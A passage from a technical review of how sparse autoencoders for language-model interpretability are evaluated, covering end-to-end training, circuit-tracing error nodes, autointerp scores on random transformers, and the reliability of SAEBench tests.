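|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
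| Predictions and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the SAE trained to match only the predictions, the model's activations at every later layer were much further from the original ones than with the ordinary SAE. The model was reaching similar predictions in a different way, perhaps by using a transformation in a later layer that it normally uses for something else. The SAE's latents were also not robust across random seeds. Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the squared error at all later layers (last row of the table). The resulting SAE kept most of the gain, and the later-layer activations were about as close to the original as with the ordinary SAE.

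A low KL divergence is weaker evidence that an SAE has found what the model uses if the SAE was trained to minimise it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a measure loses value when it becomes a target, but argue that an explanation should explain more of a network's performance. Their own result at the later layers is a good reason for caution, because it shows that an SAE can reach a low KL divergence by means other than finding what the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim give another reason. When they pushed activations along the decoder directions of individual latents, end-to-end latents did not affect the model's predictions more than ordinary ones, and latents trained only on predictions affected them least. But they compared SAEs with similar L0 values, which may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs, since these explain more with the same number of latents.

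End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, and faster methods now achieve much the same result. Karvonen fine-tunes on the last 25 million tokens, rescaling the KL divergence term at every step so that it has the same weight as MSE. On Gemma 2 2B, this took about half as long as full end-to-end training and matched or beat it for k = 40, 80 and 160, but did worse for k = 20.

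Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the SAE fixed and adjust the language model instead. They add a small trainable correction to each weight matrix in the layers they adapt, and train the corrections until the spliced model's predictions resemble the original's. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the two models after training on only 15 million tokens. However, the researcher is now studying a slightly different model. That difference would matter for a safety case unless the developer deployed the adjusted model.

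Karvonen found that once one of these fixes has lowered the loss, applying another gains little. A very small correction to the SAE, limited to two directions, gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. He concludes that SAEs trained on MSE share a source of error that is easy to correct. If so, part of an SAE's downstream loss may have little to do with the quality of its latents, and a design that lowers the loss may only be making the same easy correction.

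### Several SAEs at once

Tracing a computation through a model requires SAEs at several layers, and the damage to the model's predictions grows quickly as SAEs are added. Chen and colleagues spliced public SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at five layers at once, and the model's loss rose to almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Seven SAEs at a different set of layers gave a loss of 7.83, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number. Adjusting the model around those seven SAEs reduced the loss to 2.78.

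The usual solution in circuit tracing is to add the errors back. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's models with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were harder than ordinary text because the team kept only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

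To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and correct each prediction of an MLP's output by adding a fixed "error node", equal to the difference between the true value and the prediction. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but this is no evidence of faithfulness, because it would match however bad the transcoder was. They calculate two scores to measure how much of the explanation avoids error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than an error node. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt. In one example, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders at each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

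Another test examined whether the reconstructed model responds to changes as the original does. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

Sometimes the error nodes hide the whole mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that asked it to write malware that searches for passwords, with the request disguised by scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had set off the refusal. They point out that such text is unlike the transcoder's usual input. Attempts to evade a model's safeguards often use similarly unusual text.

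Error nodes can carry specific information about the prompt. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, which presents preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, looks at how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Copying the error terms from a sentence that called for the other verb form made the model favour that form. Errors might also matter because later layers work badly on activations unlike those they normally receive, but the copying experiment suggests that this can't be the whole explanation.

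### What averages hide

Suppose an SAE works perfectly except on one token in 10,000, where it raises the loss by 5 nats. The average loss rises by 0.0005 nats. With the zeroing baseline from the earlier example, loss recovered falls from 100% to 99.995%. On the affected tokens, though, the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 150, for example from 90% to 0.6%.

Even a test set of a million tokens may be too small to detect this failure from the average change in loss. If the change varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.0005, the same size as the effect. The 99.9th percentile of the damage wouldn't reveal the failure either, because the worst one in 1,000 tokens lie beyond that point and the failure affects only one in 10,000.

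Averages can mislead even when failures are common. The verb-agreement project scored a circuit of about 1,000 nodes by how much of the model's preference for the correct verb it reproduced, on a scale like that of loss recovered. The average was 0.833. But on some prompts the model had hardly any preference, so the score's denominator was close to zero and its values were extreme. When the researchers kept only the roughly one-third of prompts on which the model was confident, the average fell to 0.526. Even that average described few of the prompts, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

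Rare failures are much easier to find in a test set built around them. If the tokens on which the SAE fails all come from discussions of nerve agents, 100 tokens from such discussions would show a rise of about 5 nats, with a standard error of 0.05 under the same assumption. But the researcher has to suspect the topic beforehand, and a test set of ordinary web text may contain too few examples to prompt that suspicion.

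## Do interpretability scores show that features are real?

An SAE can preserve a model's behaviour even if nobody can make sense of its latents, so researchers also measure interpretability, meaning how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. A high score is evidence that the description fits, but only weak evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it, because SAEs can also score well on a transformer with random weights.

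### How people and language models score a latent

A human rater reads texts that activate a latent and decides whether a single explanation covers them. In both studies by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, raters answered yes, maybe or no, and wrote down the explanation if they found one.

People can rate only a few hundred latents, so most studies ask a language model instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

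1. Collect up to 15 of the texts that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to write a short description of what they have in common, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Give the description to a second copy of the language model, along with 100 test texts. Half of them activate the latent at various strengths, and the rest are random texts that do not. Ask which ones activate it.
4. Score the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 0.5.

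The result is an autointerp score. Other versions require more detailed predictions. In "fuzzing", researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In "simulation", the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the simulation on the same texts that the language model had used to write the description, so a high score doesn't show that the description works on new text.

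### When "don't stop" becomes "stop"

Gao and colleagues cite an example from earlier OpenAI work on explaining neurons. One unit activated at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every use of "stop" got a high score.

This description has perfect recall, because it predicts every case in which the unit is active. Its precision is poor, because the unit is inactive in most of the cases it predicts. Suppose 1% of all texts contain "stop", and 2% of those contain one of the two phrases. The description's precision is then 2%. In the four-step test above, it would still correctly classify all 50 activating texts and about 99% of the random ones, for a score of 0.995. If the researcher replaced the random texts with 50 inactive texts that all contained "stop", the score would fall to 0.5.

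Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because latents become more specific. Measuring precision properly takes a lot of compute, since a language model has to check the description against many texts. Their alternative uses less compute by replacing English descriptions with short token patterns, but it can have the opposite problem. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.56.

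Random test texts can also hide absorption. If a "starts with E" latent doesn't activate on "elephant", its description is wrong for that word, but few random texts would include it. Tian and colleagues' tests on newly written texts also showed that a high score does not guarantee that a latent activates reliably.

Descriptions based on a latent's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* checked for this by rescoring descriptions on random text fragments, and concluded that the high scores did not depend on the strongest examples. Sparse latents are rarely active on random fragments, so this check probably understates their advantage over denser alternatives.

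### Blinded ratings of SAE designs

In their paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 342 interpretability ratings of latents from gated and L1 SAEs, 150 for Pythia-2.8B and 192 for Gemma-7B. Raters did not know which design a latent came from. The analysis counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, and paired gated with L1 ratings by the same person for the same part of the same model. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.060. This is weak evidence that gated latents are more interpretable.

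In the JumpReLU study, five blinded raters each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, split equally among the gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs. The 405 ratings showed no clear difference between the designs, but with 135 ratings per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. If about half of the latents get a "yes", the difference between two designs has a standard error of about six percentage points.

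Rajamanoharan and colleagues also ran the simulation test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gated SAEs had a slightly lower average correlation than JumpReLU SAEs, but the correlation varied far more among latents within each design than between the two designs.

The designs differ much more in fidelity. Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for the same loss recovered, and JumpReLU SAEs do better still. Better fidelity therefore did not make latents noticeably easier to interpret, at least in samples of this size. People can notice larger differences, and they found the latents produced by Anthropic's tanh penalty less interpretable.

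### Trained SAEs on random transformers

An interpretability score that measures what a model has learned should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained every SAE normally and randomised only the transformer.

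They used three kinds of random transformer. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with a new random one every time the token occurred.

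On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for trained and random transformers overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar. In the smallest models, random transformers scored lower on interpretability than trained ones. That fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

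The descriptions of latents from random transformers may have been accurate. A random transformer still produces related activations each time the same word appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. "The word 'river'" may then describe the latent correctly, although the transformer has learned nothing about rivers.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy of this spread is 0 if all of the activation falls on one token and ln 8, or about 2.1, if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained transformers, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents become more abstract. In random transformers, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy does not measure abstractness directly, but it differed between trained and random transformers in a way that the average interpretability scores did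 not.

Sparse structure in the input can survive random weights. If an input is a sparse sum Σ z_i d_i, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Σ z_i (W d_i). This changes the directions but not the strengths z_i, so the sum stays sparse. Random layers might also create sparse structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations, but they did not determine which matters more in transformers.

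The result may not extend beyond language. In chess experiments by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that sparse patterns in text often match meaningful concepts because a rare word usually has a specific meaning, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

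### Partly random SAEs on trained transformers

Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the language model trained and making part of the SAE random. A "frozen decoder" has random decoder directions that never change, while the encoder learns normally. A "frozen encoder" has random encoder directions, while the thresholds and decoder learn. A "soft-frozen decoder" starts with random directions that can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

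The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent classifies texts by properties such as topic or language, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

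| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average autointerp score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. These figures come from a single training run, and autointerp scores are noisy, as the next section discusses. The frozen encoder did much worse, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

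Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is fair for some scores but not for reconstruction. The soft-frozen SAE left about 1.5 times as much variance unexplained as the trained one, and the frozen encoder left about 3.5 times as much. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

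Some of the scores may be similar because the tests are weak. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any topic by chance. The editing test also trains a mask to select which latents to change, so it can search for useful combinations even among random directions. At layer 19 of Gemma, every BatchTopK version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

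### How defenders of SAEs can reply

One reply is that the soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. If r is a latent's random starting direction and d is a feature's direction at right angles to r, the SAE can learn the direction 0.8r + 0.6d, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder direction has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but a cosine of 0.6 could still make a latent quite informative. The latent's encoder can also learn to detect when the feature is present.

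The reply doesn't explain all of the results. When Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, the highest possible cosine in this example fell to 0.31, but probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score was still 0.68. They did not report autointerp scores under this stricter limit, so the reply could still explain the closest match, the autointerp scores of 0.88 and 0.90.

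Another objection is that latents may represent concepts in groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues respond that researchers label and steer individual latents, so success with groups would not justify these uses. They also tested classifiers that used five latents, and report that trained SAEs still had only a modest advantage. But the gap between the trained SAE and the best frozen version was wider with five latents than with one in five of six comparisons, which gives the objection some support.

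Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the simulation test on a fully random, untrained JumpReLU SAE attached to a trained model. Its correlation was markedly lower than those of trained SAEs, but still clearly above zero. Training therefore improves an SAE's interpretability score, but an SAE can get part of that score without any training.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained transformers learn. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new SAE design and comparing them on every score used to support it. An autointerp score of 0.90 is much weaker evidence for a new design if a partly random SAE scores 0.88 than if it scores 0.60.

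### Random weights in medical imaging

Tests based on independent labels can detect what a random model lacks. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on about 910,000 CT and MRI images. The SAEs took their inputs from two trained vision models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and from a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For the random copy, as in Heap and colleagues' study, only the SAE was trained.

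SAEs explained 59% to 92% of the variance for the random model, 89% to 94% for trained BiomedParse and 65% to 84% for DINOv3, depending on the settings. At its best, SAE reconstruction was better for the random model than for DINOv3.

The classification results were very different. Wesp and colleagues tested how well the latents could identify anatomy, using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. SAEs on the random model scored only 0.61 to 0.65. The trained models' original outputs scored about 0.91, and the best SAEs kept 90% of that score for BiomedParse and 93% for DINOv3.

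Wesp and colleagues also used organ labels to score how consistently a latent's top images showed the same anatomy. The random model scored 0.04 to 0.20, well below DINOv3's 0.36 to 0.71. BiomedParse ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so some SAEs on a trained model did no better than those on a random one. They left the random model out of their tests of written descriptions, so their results don't show whether automated interpretability scoring would have detected the difference.

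### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

If interpretability scores identified features that a model uses, we might expect SAEs with higher scores to give better control over the model's output. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 SAEs, 30 on each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-3B, covering five designs and six sparsity levels.

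For each SAE, the researchers calculated an average autointerp score and then steered the model with 100 latents that had descriptions. A language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the described concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which penalises a low rating heavily. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero in any rating gives a score of zero.

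The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. There was no clear relationship at an L0 of about 520 or more.

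Many latents have little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues also selected latents by their effect. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. They then grouped latents by the size of the change and kept the group that steered best for each SAE. Average steering scores at least roughly doubled. On Gemma 2 2B, the average rose from 0.13 to 0.33, which is still low on a scale whose maximum is 2.

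After selection, the correlation between interpretability and final steering score fell to 0.08 (p = 0.26, not statistically significant). The more interpretable SAE was better at steering only about 54% of the time. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the study, reported a correlation of −0.07 because it used each SAE's percentage improvement instead of its final steering score.

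Wang and colleagues show that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor guide to how well its best latents can control the model. They don't show that the latents best suited to steering are hard to interpret, because the interpretability score still described the SAE as a whole, while the new steering score covered only the selected latents. Testing that claim would require comparing the two scores latent by latent. Poor steering also doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless, since it might represent something that the model uses only in combination with other information.

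## Do standard benchmarks identify the better autoencoder?

No single score measures everything researchers want from an SAE, so they often compare designs on SAEBench, a suite of eight tests. SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably do better at the suite's practical tasks. An audit from May 2026 found that two of the tests can give a worse SAE a higher score than a better one, and that most of the others are poor at distinguishing similar SAEs.

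### What SAEBench measures

Earlier sections covered loss recovered, autointerp and absorption. The other five tests check whether latents separate concepts for which researchers have labelled data:

| Test | What researchers do | Result for a good SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Classify texts, for example by language, using only the few latents most relevant to the label | High accuracy |
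| RAVEL (the "editing score" of the previous section) | Replace some latents' strengths on the word "Paris" with their strengths on "Tokyo" | The model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language |
| Unlearning | Force latents linked to dangerous biology to negative values whenever they activate | The model fails biology questions but still answers others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Ablate latents linked to a misleading cue that a classifier has learned to use | The classifier becomes more accurate |
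| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablate the latents that matter most to one of several classifiers | Only that classifier gets worse |

For SCR, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier therefore learns to use gender as well as profession. They ablate the latents most closely linked to gender, then test the classifier on biographies with every combination of profession and gender. Suppose its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, while a classifier trained without the misleading cue reaches 90%. Ablation has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between them, so the score is 0.5.

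TPP measures the side effects of ablating latents. If ablating the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.10.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss and Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth. But at an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and were at or near the top on sparse probing. Similarly, SAEs trained with p-annealing beat gated SAEs on absorption but recovered less loss. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and autointerp scores in every design, but increased absorption and usually lowered SCR scores. Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided both problems.

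Two of the Matryoshka wins come from SCR and TPP, which the audit found unreliable, but the wins on absorption and RAVEL do not depend on those tests. The advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for these tests to work.

### The same SAE, tested five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited the tests that aim to measure overall quality. These included a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

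The first check ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, with a new random seed each time. The SAE stayed the same, so any variation in its score was noise. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score:

| Test | Average score | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
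| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column shows the gap between two SAEs, each tested once, that noise alone would exceed less than 5% of the time. This gap is the standard deviation multiplied by √2, because both scores are noisy, and by 2.78, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. On TPP with 50 latents, a second SAE would need to score nearly twice as high as the first to be judged better. With fewer latents, the variation reached 42% on another SAE.

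These percentages depend partly on how close a score is to zero. In percentage terms, SCR varies almost four times as much as five-dataset probing, but its smallest reliable difference is slightly lower. By the same standard, the previous section's gap in autointerp scores between trained SAEs (0.90) and partly random ones (0.88) would barely count as reliable.

### Scores that fall during training

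For the second check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs when Chanin ablated 50 or more latents. With ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, TPP rose but SCR still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs. The steeper of these two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is large for a test on which the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.174.

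A falling score does not prove that a test is wrong. Training rewards absorption and merging, so an SAE might really get worse at separating concepts. Chanin attributes the falling scores to flaws in the tests, and the check against known answers, described below, supports that explanation for SCR.

Chanin also compared how much scores differed between the four SAEs with how much each SAE's score fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for MSE, 5.4 to 6.6 for 113-dataset probing, at most 4.2 for five-dataset probing, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for autointerp. Probing with 113 datasets probably does better than probing with five because it averages over many more tasks and tunes each classifier more carefully.

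Researchers often need to compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller nested SAEs each training step included, using three random seeds per version. On only seven of 34 scores, the choice of version explained more than a fifth of the variance, a share that chance would almost never produce. The seven were four basic measures, including MSE, plus RAVEL and probing on 113 datasets with one or five latents. On nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents, a different version scored best with each seed. That is no better than chance, since picking the best version at random would give this result on about 13 of the 34.

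MSE ranked the four versions in the same order for every seed, with one nested SAE first. Probing with five latents consistently ranked the version with two nested SAEs first instead. MSE separates SAEs more cleanly than the other tests because it is precise, but a precise measure of the wrong property would rank SAEs wrongly every time. Checking the order requires some independent knowledge of which SAE is better.

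### Artificial data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) know the true features in *SynthSAEBench* because they generate the activations from features they chose. Their standard data source has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the feature directions overlap.

To produce one activation, the program draws a random set of features, some of which tend to occur together. Among the 10,880 features that form trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", it then removes any whose parent is absent and keeps at most one child of each parent. Each remaining feature gets a random strength, which for a child also depends on its parent's strength. The program multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, then adds the results and a fixed offset to get the activation. An activation contains 34 features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only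 4,096 latents, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

They score each SAE in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests the dictionary. It pairs each latent with a different true feature for the best overall match, then averages the absolute cosines between the paired directions. The F1 score tests the encoder by treating each latent as a detector for the true feature nearest to its direction. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a latent with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 scores 0.72.

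Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction, which agrees with their results on SAEBench. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both scores, so choosing by MSE would have selected one of the worst dictionaries. The matching pursuit encoder picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. The SAEs were using the overlap between features to lower the error without finding the features themselves.

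None of the designs recovered the features fully. The best F1 was about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. The data suit SAEs because every feature is a single direction, but nobody knows how closely the data resemble a language model's activations. The rankings can also depend on the settings. For instance, L1 SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied more widely.

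### Testing the tests

For the audit's third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this artificial data, using five designs and seven values of L0. Chanin also included a perfect SAE, whose latents were the first 4,096 true features, always at the right strengths. Chanin then built artificial versions of three tests and compared their rankings of the trained SAEs with the ranking by MCC. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so this check could not cover them.

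| Latents ablated | SCR: rank correlation with MCC | TPP: rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 |

With ten latents, TPP had no correlation with MCC and a negative one with F1 (−0.69). SCR did better at that setting, but it scored the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on variants of the artificial data, though each figure comes from only five SAEs. With 500 latents, SCR tended to give higher scores to the worse SAEs.

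Sparse probing did better. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was 0.49 for detecting a single feature and 0.87 for detecting a combination. However, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test this easy can identify a bad SAE but is little help in telling which of two good ones is better. The check also used 92 artificial tasks, so it is stronger evidence for sparse probing in general than for the 113-dataset version.

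Probing has another blind spot. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent activated on the same texts as before but contributed another latent's direction. This ruins the reconstruction. Chanin also tested a random SAE with the same L0:

| Version | Probing, 113 datasets | Autointerp | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
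| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Probing and autointerp depend only on when latents activate, so they cannot detect a broken decoder. SCR and TPP detect one easily, even though they rank working SAEs poorly.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and calls probing on 113 datasets the most reliable test. The training check used only Gemma 2 2B, and the ranking check relied mainly on one artificial data source, so the order of the remaining tests could change on other models.

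### When the lowest error finds the fewest features

Bal's toy study, which an earlier section used to measure shrinkage, gives a starker example of error and recovery disagreeing. The toy model represents 22 features well in eight dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. The table shows averages over three TopK SAEs at each k:

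| k | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAEs with k = 4 found every feature, even though their error was 34 times as high as with k = 13. A likely reason is that 13 latents can describe almost any list of eight numbers, so an SAE can reach a low error without finding the right directions.

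Comparing SAEs at the same L0 partly avoids this problem. At an L0 of about 4, TopK SAEs beat L1 SAEs on both error and recovery. But at an L0 of 13 to 15, the TopK SAEs had a tenth of the L1 SAEs' error and recovered no more features (11% against 15%).

A matching direction does not guarantee that the latent responds to the feature. Bal presented each feature alone, 500 times, and recorded whether its best-matching latent ever became active. In a poor SAE with k = 13, 17 of the 22 latents never did. In a good SAE with k = 4, two never did, even though their directions matched almost perfectly. The paper's abstract describes the 17 as features that had passed the 0.90 threshold, but according to its main text only one of them had. The other 16 had no good match, so it is less surprising that their latents never became active.

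Bal repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic training procedure. The good SAE again had two silent latents, and Bal traced both to pairs of features that point in opposite directions. One latent matches both features if the comparison ignores the sign, but the ReLU lets it activate for only one of them. An alarm based on that latent would never detect the other feature. Bal could still steer with the latent, because forcing it to a negative value raised the undetected feature's output with little effect on the others. Keeping the sign when matching would have revealed the problem.

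In the repeat, the SAE with k = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%, compared with an average of 11% in the original runs (standard deviation 6 percentage points). Only three of those 18 features had silent latents. Bal notes that the new procedure led to different weights, but this hardly explains such a large change. The contrast between k = 13 and k = 4 may therefore depend on details of the training.

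The study has a single author, uses a tiny artificial model, and ran its causal test on only one SAE for each k. Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent that matched even moderately well (a cosine of at least 0.5), and one of those seven latents never activated for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

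### Do latents recur across training runs?

When the true features are unknown, researchers can at least check whether SAEs trained with different random seeds learn the same latents. A latent that appears in one run but not in another may reflect the seed more than the model. Chanin cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents.

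Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds, and counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and one in that SAE was at least 0.7. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The matching rule may explain part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure, because they also compared encoder directions.

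Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable latents, which recurred in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%. The unstable latents contributed little on average. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This is only partly reassuring for safety work, because unstable latents also tend to be active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so averages could hide their effects.

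Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise either. But each SAE divided that part into different directions. Different divisions can describe the same space equally well, so there is no special reason to treat any single unstable latent as the model's own feature.

The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from October 2026, compared SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The study counted a latent as matched if its encoder and decoder directions both picked out the same latent in the reference SAE, with cosines above 0.7. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

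| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents matched | ReLU latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Loss recovered was close to the reference SAE's after 5 million training tokens and closer after 25 million. On absorption and autointerp, the SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored better than the reference. A team that relied on these scores might stop training at 25 million tokens, even though 83% of its BatchTopK latents would have no close match in the reference SAE.

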